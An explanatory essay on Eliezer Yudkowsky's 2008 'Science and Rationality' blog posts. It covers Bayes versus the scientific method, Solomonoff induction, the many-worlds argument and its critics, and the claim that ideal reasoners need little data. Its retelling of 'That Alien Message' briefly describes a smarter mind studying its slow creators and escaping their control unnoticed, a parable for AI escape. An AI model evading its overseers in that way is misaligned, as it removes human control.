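# Yudkowsky's "Science and Rationality" posts: Bayes against the scientific method

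## The 2008 posts and the ideas they rely on

"Science and Rationality" is a series of fourteen blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The posts appeared in May 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of human judgement that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. They contrast two standards for belief. The first, which most people learn as the scientific method, is to derive a new prediction from a theory, run the experiment, and accept the theory if the prediction holds. The second is probability theory, which assigns each hypothesis a degree of belief based on whatever evidence exists, even before a decisive experiment. Yudkowsky argued that the two can disagree, and that when they do, people should follow probability theory. He also argued that a perfect reasoner could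 learn about the world from far less observation than scientists use.

The posts grew out of a longer series on quantum mechanics, which began on 9 April 2008 according to the Alignment Forum's *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, a guide that lists the contrast between science and Bayesianism among the digressions. On 11 May Yudkowsky summed up the case for the "many-worlds" reading of quantum mechanics, and the first of the fourteen posts went up the next day:

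- 12 May, *The Failures of Eld Science*: a short story in which students of the future ask why physicists stayed confused about quantum theory for over thirty years.
- 13 May, *The Dilemma*: many-worlds as a case where the scientific method and probability theory disagree.
- 14 May, *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*: why the scientific method rests on distrust of individual reasoning.
- 15 May, *When Science Can't Help*: questions that matter now but that nobody can yet test.
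- 16 May, *Science Isn't Strict Enough*: the freedom to test any hypothesis, against the single degree of belief that the evidence supports.
- 17 May, *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?*: Yudkowsky's answer is no, at least not from their standard training.
- 18 May, *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*: no procedure guarantees sound reasoning, the Bayesian one included.
- 18 May, *Changing the Definition of Science*: where Yudkowsky parts from philosophers who already wanted to recast science in Bayesian terms.
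- 20 May, *Faster Than Science*: scientists must find good hypotheses before anyone can test them.
- 21 May, *Einstein's Speed*: Einstein as a man who reached a correct theory on little data.
- 22 May, *That Alien Message*: a parable about how much a civilisation of geniuses could infer from a few pictures.
- 23 May, *My Childhood Role Model*: the range from "village idiot" to Einstein is a small part of the scale of possible intelligence.
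- 30 May, *Einstein's Superpowers*: Einstein's ability was not a magical gift.
- 31 May, *Class Project*: the students from the opening story get one month to produce a theory of quantum gravity.

The posts later moved to the discussion site LessWrong, and in 2015 they were included in the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The book's *Science and Rationality* page lists them in their original order but omits the posts on time and physics that Yudkowsky wrote in the last week of May. *Rationality Reading Group*, a 2016 guide for people reading the book together, places them on pages 1187 to 1265.

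### What "Science" means in the posts

Yudkowsky's target is "Science" with a capital S. In *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* he explained that this means the idealised form of science, as distinct from the social process. *The Dilemma* describes the ideal. A new theory must make new experimental predictions that distinguish it from the old one, and researchers then test them. If the prediction succeeds, the theory wins, and if it fails, the theory's lead proponent publicly recants. Where the theory came from does not matter. Credit for a successful prediction goes to the people who made it in advance, not to those who later propose a rival theory that fits the same results.

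Yudkowsky thought this design was clever. For centuries, people had persuaded themselves of elegant nonsense without testing it, and individual researchers cling to their own ideas. The rule uses that stubbornness. A scientist who wants to win has to run an experiment that could go the other way, and the demand for replication makes cheating risky. He compared the arrangement to libertarian economics, which tries to get good results out of selfish people without first reforming them, and he thought both keep working tolerably well when people behave badly.

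The rule leaves out much of what working scientists do, such as judging which ideas are plausible and deciding which ones deserve a year of laboratory time. A commenter called "poke" made this point against Yudkowsky, arguing that scientists spend much of their training learning to form relevant hypotheses, so the fault lay in his description and not in science. Peter Turney, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of science, commented on *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* that the "Science" of the posts is essentially the view of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation. Turney added that later philosophers have extensively criticised and revised that view.

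Yudkowsky replied to "poke" in *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?*. He granted that great mentors may pass on skills they cannot put into words, but saw no sign of a standard training in reasoning from thin evidence. His example was Roger Penrose, a world-class physicist who believes consciousness depends on quantum gravity. The reply is fair, but one eminent physicist's views about the mind are weak evidence about how well physicists choose hypotheses in physics. The critics' point therefore narrows the posts' target to a rule as popular books and classrooms present it, which Yudkowsky's circle calls "Traditional Rationality". LessWrong Wiki's *Traditional rationality* traces it to readings of Popper, Richard Feynman, Thomas Kuhn and Martin Gardner. Whether practising scientists reason as badly as someone who knew only that rule is a separate question.

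### Bayes' theorem and bits of evidence

"Bayes" is Yudkowsky's shorthand for the rival standard, after the theorem that says how evidence should change a degree of belief. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in.

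*Science Isn't Strict Enough* uses a standard example. Suppose that 1% of women who come for routine screening have breast cancer, that 80% of women with cancer get a positive mammogram, and that 10% of women without it get one too. A woman tests positive. Her prior odds of having cancer were 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, so her odds are now 8 to 99, which is a probability of 8/107, or about 7.5%. Counting the women gives the same result. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 others, 990 test positive. So 80 of the 1,070 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 7.5%.

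Yudkowsky stresses that the inputs fix this number, so nobody gets to adjust it. A doctor may not stay at 1% because one test seems too little to go on, or round up to "probably cancer" to be safe. Science, by contrast, has three verdicts (confirmed, refuted, not yet tested), and a researcher is free to believe more or less anything about a hypothesis that hasn't been tested.

Because likelihood ratios multiply, it is convenient to measure evidence on a logarithmic scale, where they add. One bit of evidence for a hypothesis doubles its odds. Yudkowsky uses this convention in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, the long essay that follows the fourteen posts in the book. A positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by 8, so it carries 3 bits. Raising the woman's odds from 1:99 to even would take a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits. Three positive results would supply 9 bits,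 which is more than enough, but only if the tests' errors were independent, and for repeated mammograms of the same woman they would not be.

The cancer case has two possible answers, but a physicist looking for a new law faces an enormous number of candidates, which together are called the hypothesis space. In a modest space of 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, the true one starts at odds of 1 to 1,023. Ten bits of evidence in its favour multiply those odds by 1,024, which makes it about as likely as all the others together. Doubling the size of the space adds one bit to the evidence needed, so that amount grows slowly even when the number of hypotheses grows very fast. Much of the optimism in the later posts rests on this arithmetic.

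### Where the priors come from

Screening statistics supply the prior for breast cancer, but no such table exists for a theory of gravity. A critic may fairly ask whether the exactness of Bayes' theorem matters if each person can pick their own prior. Yudkowsky answered in *Science Isn't Strict Enough* that lacking a table does not let people choose any prior they like: "It means you have a new guessing problem". He proposed to guide the guess by simplicity, in a technical sense. In *The Dilemma* he suggested writing rival physical theories as computer programs and counting the lines of code.

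The exact version of this idea is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, since a one-line program can print them. A million digits generated by flipping a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. On this view, a law of nature is a short program that reproduces a long record of observations.

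The measure depends on the programming language. But a fixed program can translate one language into another, so a string's complexity in the two languages differs by at most the translator's length, however long the string is. That limit can still be large compared with the difference in complexity between two short theories, which leaves some room for reasonable people to start from different priors.

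In the early 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised a complete method of prediction based on simplicity. Solomonoff induction treats data as a long string of 0s and 1s, and its hypotheses are all the programs that could print such a string. Each program of length L bits gets a starting weight of 2^−L, the chance that L tosses of a fair coin would spell it out. No complete program may be the opening part of another, which ensures that the weights add up to no more than 1. As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output conflicts with them. To predict the next digit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

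Suppose two programs both fit all the data so far, one 10 bits long and the other 15. The shorter one has 2^5, or 32, times the weight, so the longer one would need 5 bits of evidence in its favor to catch up. A complicated theory can win, but only if the data favor it by enough to offset its extra length.

If the shortest program that generates the true stream is K bits long, a predictor that always bets on the digit with more weight behind it will make at most K mistakes. Whenever it bets wrongly, it discards programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total started at no more than 1, so after m mistakes at most 2^−m remains. But the true program is never discarded and keeps its weight of 2^−K, so m cannot exceed K. If a 1,000-bit program could generate everything a reasoner will ever observe, the reasoner would make at most 1,000 wrong bets. The argument doesn't limit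 how much data the reasoner may need, since a billion digits may go by before one distinguishes two surviving programs.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, however large or fast it is. The method requires knowing which programs print the observed data, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing anything might still print the right string. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed either. If a short program could compute it, a slightly longer one could search for the first string with a complexity above a billion bits and print it. But by definition, no program that short can print that string.

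Yudkowsky acknowledged in *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* that the formal mathematics is impossible to apply. He treated it as a standard for judging human reasoning, and held that the Bayesian answer exists even when nobody can compute it. One reader asked what use that is when hardly anything can be computed. Another replied that some Bayesian rules need no numbers: a story with two details can never be more probable than one of the details alone, and if a result would count in favour of a theory, its absence must count against it. These rules catch real errors, but they do not rank the candidates for a new law of physics, which is the harder task Yudkowsky wants to use Bayes for.

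### The mistake behind the posts

Yudkowsky's complaint against Science came from his own history. At eighteen he had a theory of consciousness. *When Science Can't Help* gives a simplified version of it, in which consciousness comes from closed timelike curves (paths through spacetime that loop back to their own past) hidden in quantum gravity. He had read that a respectable theory needs a novel prediction, and his predicted that researchers would find that microtubules, tiny structural tubes inside neurons, can sustain coherent quantum states. He also announced that he wanted to test this, so by the standard he had learned, he had done everything right.

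About five years later he decided that the theory had been foolish from the start. It disturbed him that he could have spent ten years testing it without breaking the rule of Science, so long as he admitted defeat at the end. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough* he wrote that he had meanwhile been studying E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who treated probability as an extension of logic, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who catalogued systematic errors in human judgement. From them he took a stricter standard, by which he could have told himself in advance, "You picked the wrong hypothesis to test, dunderhead." The rule of Science does not cover that mistake because it applies only after somebody has chosen what to test.

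Yudkowsky preferred the commenter Nick Tarleton's explanation of the problem to his own. Tarleton argued that a community has good reason to let its members test strange ideas, since nobody trusts the elders to rule on them beforehand, but that individuals go wrong when they adopt that tolerance as their own standard of belief. Yudkowsky compared this distinction to the difference between "Cigarettes shouldn't be illegal" and "Go smoke a Marlboro."

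This is the most persuasive part of the posts. Almost any working scientist would agree that being testable does not make an idea worth testing. The anecdote gives less support to the claim that Bayes is the cure. Yudkowsky never set out a prior for his old theory or a likelihood ratio for any evidence about it. Instead, he observed in *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?* that the theory felt like an explanation of consciousness but led him to expect nothing new about how conscious experience seems from the inside. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the theory. He says he reached it through a Bayesian analysis, but a sensible thesis adviser could have raised it without one.

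Yudkowsky acknowledged that mistakes do more damage under the stricter standard. A scientist who errs wastes some years until another experiment corrects the mistake, but a person who reasons ahead of the evidence can make one mistake in a hundred steps and reach any conclusion, however wrong. He therefore thought teaching scientists probability theory would not be nearly enough, and that they would also need training in the ways their own minds go wrong.

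### Two separate claims

The posts conflate two claims that need different evidence. The first, about method, is that when Science and probability theory disagree, a person should believe what probability theory supports, even if no new prediction has yet come true. The second, about data, is that an ideal reasoner would need very little observation to reach the truth. Yudkowsky put the second claim most directly in *Changing the Definition of Science*, where he wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence could use "enormously less sensory information than a human scientist" and still come to correct conclusions. This differs from the more familiar idea that a machine might think faster than people do, because a fast thinker can still lack enough evidence.

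Neither claim implies the other. Someone could believe that a perfect reasoner would need only a handful of observations and still advise people to stick to Science, because people make mistakes that only experiments correct. Someone else could treat probability theory as the final authority on belief and expect that, by its rules, the existing data leave many hypotheses plausible for most open questions in physics or biology, so the next step is to build an instrument and collect more data.

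## When Science and Bayes disagree: the case of many-worlds

To support his claim about method, Yudkowsky needed a case where the two standards give different answers. He took one from quantum mechanics, which describes a physical system by a wavefunction that gives each possible state a number called an amplitude. An equation that Erwin Schrödinger devised in 1926 governs how the amplitudes change. Several states can have amplitudes at once, which physicists call a superposition. An electron's spin might have an amplitude of 0.6 for "up" and 0.8 for "down", but anyone who measures it finds either up or down. Under the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude, which is 36% for up and 64% for down.

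The traditional explanation of the single result is an added rule called collapse. When the physicist makes a measurement, the wavefunction shrinks to the state that the physicist found, and the rest vanishes. Many-worlds, which the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, drops that rule. Schrödinger's equation then applies to the measuring device and the physicist as well, so they join the superposition. The physicist has seen "up" in one branch and "down" in another. Contact with air, light and other matter soon makes it practically impossible for the branches to affect each other. This process, called decoherence, is why nobody notices the other branch.

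In *The Dilemma* Yudkowsky argued that probability theory settles the choice between many-worlds and collapse. Both theories fit every experiment so far equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and their odds still equal the prior odds. The priors depend on simplicity, measured by program length. A program for collapse would contain everything in the program for many-worlds, plus some code to delete branches. If that code took 20 bits, many-worlds would be about a million times more probable. The extra worlds don't make many-worlds less probable, because the measure ignores how much a program generates.

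Under the rule of Science, collapse is preferred to many-worlds because it came first and many-worlds has so far made no new prediction that anyone has tested. Yudkowsky thought collapse was preferred only because somebody happened to propose it first. He also rejected the excuse that physicists are human and sometimes fall short of the scientific ideal. The physicists who don't accept many-worlds are "obeying the rules of Science", he wrote, so if they are wrong, the rules are at fault.

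He chose physics because he thought it offered clear-cut cases. In healthcare or economics, people may be unable to say formally which hypothesis is simplest or what the evidence supports. In the many-worlds debate, nobody disputed the evidence, and he thought it equally clear which theory was simpler. But his interest went beyond physics. In a comment, he wrote that Science rarely goes wrong on questions that are easy to test, and that he cared about questions nobody can test yet but which will have important consequences.

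### Safety at the price of speed

Yudkowsky also gave an argument for the rule. He wrote that if physicists adopt many-worlds because it sounds more elegant, they give up what stops people from putting angels into every theory on the same grounds. He doubted that lessons in Solomonoff induction would solve the problem. His example was Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved a famous theorem about Bayesian reasoners. Aumann, an Orthodox Jew, helped with a project to test the Torah for hidden prophecies and concluded that the project had failed to confirm them. Yudkowsky, an atheist, did not want Aumann to think that knowing the mathematics made experiments unnecessary.

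*Science Doesn’t Trust Your Rationality* develops this defence. Yudkowsky wrote that the founders of modern science decided to trust nobody, rather than replace trust in Aristotle with trust in themselves. The resulting rule makes it hard for an elegant but mistaken theory to gain acceptance, though a correct theory with no new prediction may wait decades. He granted that one can see Science as a rough approximation to probability theory, but warned that letting Bayes override its verdicts "is not a trivial step".

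Yudkowsky claimed that an individual who can do the Bayesian reasoning properly should believe the result, even when the scientific community has not accepted it. Some readers misread this as a proposal to replace science with Bayes. One critic on LessWrong objected that his claim implies the broader proposal, since professional scientists ought to adopt any method that gives systematically better answers. Another reader replied with an analogy to a hedge maze. Someone who studies the layout first and remembers the fastest route will beat someone who turns left at every fork, but turning left is better advice for people who can't remember the route.

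The maze answers the logical objection but leaves a practical one. People who override the rule should, over time, be right more often than people who follow it. Yudkowsky later pointed to Einstein's confidence before the tests, but these two posts give no examples of such success. They rely on many-worlds, where no experiment has yet shown who is right.

### The case for keeping the rule

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2010), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, denied that there was a dilemma. Many philosophers regard Bayesian reasoning as a successful model of how science works, so he could not see how the two could be opposed. He argued that for many-worlds the data do not change the priors, which leaves only simplicity and elegance as grounds for choosing. Pigliucci considered these criteria hard to justify and said they had often favoured the wrong theory in the history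 of physics.

A commenter, "ianpollock", replied that Pigliucci had taken the word "Bayes" too literally, since Yudkowsky uses it for a whole view of rationality that includes a preference for simple hypotheses. He added that for any scientific theory, he could invent five rivals that no experiment could tell apart from it. This is a good reply, because everyone relies on something besides data to judge hypotheses. No experiment could count against the claim that every electron contains an undetectable angel, yet nobody would give that claim even odds.

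Pigliucci's historical point is harder to answer. Physicists who looked for the simplest option might have expected neutrinos to have no mass, but they do. A Bayesian can say that the method should work this way, with evidence correcting a mistaken prior. But if many-worlds and its rivals never differ in any test, no evidence will correct a mistaken prior about them.

Another argument for the rule is that scientists have to persuade each other, and they start from different priors. Suppose one physicist gives a new theory odds of 100 to 1 in favour and a colleague gives it 100 to 1 against. If an experiment then gives a result that the theory made 10,000 times more likely, the first physicist moves to a million to one in favour and the second to 100 to 1 in favour. They now agree for practical purposes, and neither had to explain where their prior came from. An argument from simplicity can't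 produce this agreement between people who disagree about what is simple. Changing theories is also harder for a community than for one person, because many people have to retrain.

Another problem is deciding who may make an exception to the rule. *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* ends by asking whether readers think they are smarter than the rule assumes. One commenter observed that most people do, including most of those who would apply the rule to everybody else, and that most of them must be wrong. The training in bias that Yudkowsky recommended would help, but people who have fooled themselves will usually believe the training worked. The reader whose comment prompted *The Dilemma* had a better instinct. This reader now found many-worlds obvious but was still "suspicious of myself for believing the first believable explanation I met."

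The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in *The Knowledge Machine* (2020) that modern science depends on an "iron rule" that scientists must settle their disputes only by empirical tests. He gave a reason for keeping the rule even among people who reason well. His main example in the chapter *The Supremacy of Observation* is William Whewell, the Cambridge scholar who coined the word "scientist". Whewell believed that God had repeatedly created new species, and that theology could help explain the gaps in the fossil record. Yet in 1837 he insisted that geologists leave theology out of their work.

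Strevens admits that this makes little sense as logic. Two children looking for the same lost dog should tell each other what they have found. But he thinks the restriction made science productive. Many scholars will put their effort into philosophy or theology if it can win them an argument, so a rule that only measurements count makes them measure things, including tiny details that hardly anyone would otherwise care about. The rule also protected science from Whewell's belief that God had a part in the history of life, which he held as firmly as any observation. Darwin published a natural explanation about twenty years later.

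Strevens's argument is strong against replacing science with Bayes, but it does little to weaken Yudkowsky's narrower claim. The iron rule covers journals and conferences, and scientists may think what they like in private. Newton, for example, spent decades on alchemy and published none of it. A physicist may likewise believe in many-worlds on grounds of simplicity, as long as they keep that argument out of the official debate. So on Strevens's account, physicists who privately reject many-worlds are not simply obeying the rules, as Yudkowsky said they were, because the rules don't cover private belief.

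### Is many-worlds the shorter program?

Yudkowsky compared the laws of the two theories, but Solomonoff induction ranks programs that print an observer's data. A program that only runs Schrödinger's equation prints the whole wavefunction, which contains every result of every measurement, while a physicist's notebook has one result for each measurement. To print only the notebook's results, the program also needs rules, sometimes called bridge rules, that link the laws of a universe to what a particular observer sees.

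The bridge rules have to supply the right probabilities. The electron example has two branches, one for each result. If the program only counted branches, it would give each result a 50% chance, but experiments find 36% and 64%. Many-worlds therefore needs the Born rule. If someone could derive the rule from Schrödinger's equation, it would add nothing to the program. Otherwise many-worlds has an added rule too, and its advantage over collapse shrinks.

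Physicists and philosophers have proposed several derivations of the Born rule. Stephen Hsu (2015), in *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics*, argued that those based on how an observer should reason or bet are circular, because they assume from the start that the observer isn't in one of the branches where long runs of results violate the rule. Allan Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*, appealed to a theorem that if the weight of a branch may not depend on how one divides up the wavefunction, it has to be the square of the amplitude. The theorem explains why the rule uses squares and not, say, cubes, but not why an observer should treat the weight of a branch as the chance of being in it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this problem was unsolved. He praised Robin Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal for deriving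 the Born rule from the wavefunction alone, but did not present it as established.

The program must also specify which branch the observer is in. A collapse program needs just as much extra information, though some critics count this only against many-worlds. Suppose a physicist makes 1,000 measurements, each with two equally likely results. A many-worlds program needs 1,000 bits to specify which branch contains the physicist's notebook, and a collapse program needs 1,000 bits to specify the results of the collapses, so these bits don't favor either theory.

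The remaining parts of the two programs are hard to compare. A collapse program must define a measurement and delete the other branches when one occurs, and the traditional theory never defined a measurement exactly. A many-worlds program must find an observer in the wavefunction and read off what that observer remembers. Defenders of many-worlds answer that every theory needs a similar step, so the collapse program is still longer. Critics answer that bridge rules that select one result and ignore the others do the same job as collapse. A LessWrong post, *Demystifying Born's rule*, applied the same kind of reasoning and favored pilot-wave theory, in which particles always have definite positions and the wavefunction guides them.

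Many-worlds may still have the shortest program. But Yudkowsky claimed "strict simplicity", which people could check by counting lines of code, and *The Dilemma* includes neither program. The comparison would depend on lines that nobody has agreed how to write.

### Simple in which language?

Even if someone wrote both programs, their lengths would depend on the programming language. Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) illustrates the problem with a string that begins with ten zeros. In an ordinary language such as Python, "print zeros forever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then ones forever", but in a language with different basic operations, the second program can be shorter. A reasoner who used that language would expect the next digit to be a one, and Solomonoff's theory gives no grounds for calling the language unreasonable.

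The usual defence is that a translator program limits how much a string's complexity can differ between two languages. Tom Sterkenburg (2026) showed in *Solomonoff Induction* that this helps little with a single case. If the two languages are chosen in advance, the difference matters less and less as the data grow. But if someone starts with a particular string and then chooses the languages, they can make the difference as large as they like.

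Defenders also point out that reasoners who start with different languages will almost certainly converge on the same predictions as they see more data. That doesn't help with many-worlds, because the convergence is in what people expect to observe, and supporters of collapse and many-worlds already agree on that.

Neth found a further problem with this defence. Since no computer can run Solomonoff induction, people would have to approximate it, and different approximations need not converge. The reason comes from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction method that a computer can run, one can build a string by always choosing a digit to which the method gives no more than a 50% chance. The method will never learn the pattern, although a simple procedure produces it. Two approximations can fail on different patterns of this kind, and may disagree forever. Sterkenburg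 went further and questioned whether Solomonoff's theory supports a preference for simplicity at all. The proof that Solomonoff induction eventually learns any pattern a computer could generate relies on every hypothesis getting some weight, and does not require shorter programs to get more.

Yudkowsky's defenders have a reasonable answer in this case. If the collapse program really is the many-worlds program with a block added, it will be longer in any language not rigged to make it shorter. The choice of language is therefore a smaller worry than the bridge rules, which cast doubt on that premise.

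### What physicists believe

In 2025 *Nature* asked more than 15,000 researchers which interpretation of quantum mechanics they favoured, and just over 1,100 replied. Elizabeth Gibney (2025) reported the results in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, and Scientific American reprinted them in *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*.

| Interpretation | What happens in a measurement | Share of replies |
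|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | The system takes on a definite state, with no agreed account of how | 36% |
| Epistemic | The observer's information changes | 17% |
| Many-worlds | The wavefunction branches, and every result occurs | 15% |
| Pilot-wave | The observer finds out a state that was already definite | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The wavefunction collapses by itself, under a modified equation | 4% |

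Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and the others called it adequate or useful. Those who answered may also care more about the subject than those who didn't.

Yudkowsky expected physicists to reject many-worlds, so its low support is no argument against him. Only 20% of respondents who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of quantum mechanics chose Copenhagen, which supports his suspicion that many physicists accept the standard view without much thought.

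The survey does more to undermine the way Yudkowsky framed the choice. *The Dilemma* asks whether readers really believe that large parts of the wavefunction disappear. Most supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation don't. In the survey, 63% of them said that the wavefunction is only information about the probabilities of results, and 29% said that it represents something real. For the larger group, collapse is a change in what someone knows, so the objections to a faster-than-light physical process do not apply. Yudkowsky could answer that the information must be about something, and that physicists who won't say what it is about have not offered a rival theory. That objection is serious, but it is a different argument from counting lines of code.

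Waiting for an experiment is not pointless either. Spontaneous-collapse theories change Schrödinger's equation, so they predict small departures from standard quantum mechanics. Experimenters have looked for these departures and not found them. In the survey, 58% expected experimental results to help decide between the interpretations. Yudkowsky himself wrote in a comment that it should eventually be possible to test whether large objects obey the same quantum rules as small ones, given extreme precision, very low temperatures and perhaps a clear stretch of intergalactic space.

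## The claim that an ideal reasoner needs far less data

Yudkowsky's claim about data begins with a gap in the rule of Science, which covers how to test a theory but not how to come up with one worth testing. In *Faster Than Science* he imagined a laboratory that got its hypotheses by feeding the digits of pi to a robot-controlled Ouija board, and kept confirming them by experiment. The rule of Science allows this because it doesn't restrict where theories come from. Under probability theory, such a run of successes would be nearly impossible, because the digits of pi contain no information about what the laboratory studies. He argued that when scientists hit on a correct theory, evidence must have led them to it, whether or not they can say how.

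### Finding a theory and confirming it

Suppose a physicist is looking for the right equation among the 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, that 32 bits can specify. If they all start out equally probable, the odds on the right one are about 1 to 4.3 billion. Raising its probability to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, means multiplying those odds by about 480 million, which takes 28.8 bits of evidence. Going from 10% to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, multiplies the odds by only 81 and takes 6.3 bits. So the physicist needs more than four-fifths of the total evidence just to make the equation a long shot worth testing. The imbalance is greater in a larger space. If the equations take 100 bits to specify, reaching 10% takes about 97 bits of evidence, and going from there to 90% still takes only 6.3.

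Yudkowsky had already applied this reasoning to Einstein in his 2007 post *Einstein's Arrogance*. In 1919 British astronomers tested general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by measuring how the Sun bends starlight. When someone asked Einstein what he would have said if the result had contradicted his theory, he reportedly replied that he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

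Yudkowsky thought Einstein's confidence might have been justified, though it sounds like contempt for experiment. A physicist needs about 27 bits of evidence to single out the right theory from 100 million, whether by hunch or by formal derivation. A test that only one wrong theory in a million would pass provides about 20 bits, which still leaves about a hundred wrong theories. If general relativity took 29.3 bits to find, it would be an odd coincidence if Einstein had collected 29.5, enough to think of the theory but not enough to be confident in it. Yudkowsky concluded that Einstein probably had far more evidence than he needed to find the theory, and so had good reason to be sure of it.

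Robin Hanson replied in a comment that most theorists believe in their theories and are wrong, so Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Suppose the evidence had narrowed the 4.3 billion equations to 100, and 100 physicists each backed a different one. One of them would be right and become famous, although each theory had only a 1% chance of being correct. But luck would replace only 6.6 of the 32 bits of evidence needed to identify the right equation, and even a thousand guessers would replace only 10.

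Yudkowsky is therefore right that someone who thinks of the correct theory must usually have most of the evidence for it. His further conclusion, that such a person probably has enough evidence to be nearly certain, is much less well supported. A lucky guess can make up for a few missing bits of evidence, and that is about as many as it takes to raise a theory's probability from 10% to 90%.

If a few dozen bits of evidence can pick out an equation, science should need far less observation than it uses. Yudkowsky argued that it uses more because people waste evidence. Whenever scientists shift their beliefs for a bad reason, such as prejudice or the wish to agree with colleagues, somebody has to find extra evidence to shift them back. A prejudice that cuts a theory's odds by a factor of 1,000 takes about ten bits of evidence to undo. He added that not all of this waste is innocent, since established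 researchers sometimes keep demanding more proof long after the answer is clear.

### A message from the stars

*That Alien Message* illustrates how much a better reasoner might extract from a small amount of data. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on the present scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change, with a single star becoming 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer every 1.005 seconds. The stars are at different distances, but somebody has timed the changes so that they reach Earth in sequence.

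People record the changes as binary digits and find structure almost at once. The digits fall into groups of 32, each made of four groups of 8. After 16,384 digits, or about four and a half hours, the sequence starts to repeat with small differences, as one row of pixels resembles the next. The stars stop changing after seven weeks and 4,194,304 digits, which form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 digits in each cell. All the digits would fit in half a megabyte.

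After years of analysis, the two leading theories are that the grid is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space, or that it is the starting position of a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under fixed rules. Researchers sometimes show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 digits rule out the leading automaton theories and fit small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space. Physicists work out equations for the movements, but have to make major changes ten years later, when a third grid shows how the objects accelerate. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as predicted. By then the humans have inferred much of the physics of another universe from four grids totaling about 16.8 million bits.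 Over the following ages they learn to understand the senders, who are slow and not very bright, and eventually escape their control unnoticed.

Yudkowsky concluded that Einstein was "a million light-years" away from using his observations efficiently. He wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be under direct consideration, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He thought the machine might guess it from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends under its own weight.

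Yudkowsky thought an ideal reasoner would need far less data because much of the work needs none. Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry of curved space decades before Einstein had a use for it. Yudkowsky thought people would still have invented the mathematics of projection without ever seeing a three-dimensional world in a flat picture, and calculus without ever seeing a ball speed up. He also thought the laws of physics were "not that complicated in an absolute sense", so a mind that tried the simplest mathematics first would reach them fairly early.

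The hedge changes what the webcam sentence means. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method, gives some weight to every computable hypothesis before it sees any frame, so it includes general relativity from the start. The sentence is interesting only if it describes a machine that can examine a limited number of theories and has a reason to include general relativity among them. A computational physicist who writes as titotal has disputed that version of the claim at length.

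The story makes the claim vivid but can't confirm it, because Yudkowsky invented a message that contains enough information to work out the senders' physics. A planet of geniuses spends ten years on the first grid and settles on one theory only after receiving 128 new digits. This fits the view that a superb reasoner needs little data but still needs some new data.

### The limits that Yudkowsky accepts

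People sometimes objected to Yudkowsky that there is a limit to how much anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He agreed, and said that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses with 90% of the probability predict that the next digit will be 1, and the others predict 0. There is a 10% chance of a 0, which would eliminate 90% of the probability, and a 90% chance of a 1, which would eliminate 10%. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. An even split gives the highest expected loss, 50%.

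He also accepted that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and that a digit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he thought that people who cite such limits imagine they are close to human performance. A supernova's power is limited too, he wrote, but a flame-retardant suit is no protection against one. If every bit could halve the possibilities, a thousand bits would be enough to single out one hypothesis from 2^1000, and the first grid alone has over four million bits.

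This refutes the objection that data limits make such feats impossible in principle. Whether a particular feat is possible still depends on how much of the data is relevant to the question. Most of the bits in a picture of an apple, for example, encode colour, shadow and the wall behind it. Yudkowsky was willing to bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to using its data with full efficiency.

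Solomonoff proved a stronger result in 1978 about how well his method predicts. It covers data with an element of chance, where the best anyone can do is to give the right probability for each digit. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the method gives to a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over an endless stream of data, has a limit:

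total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 × K

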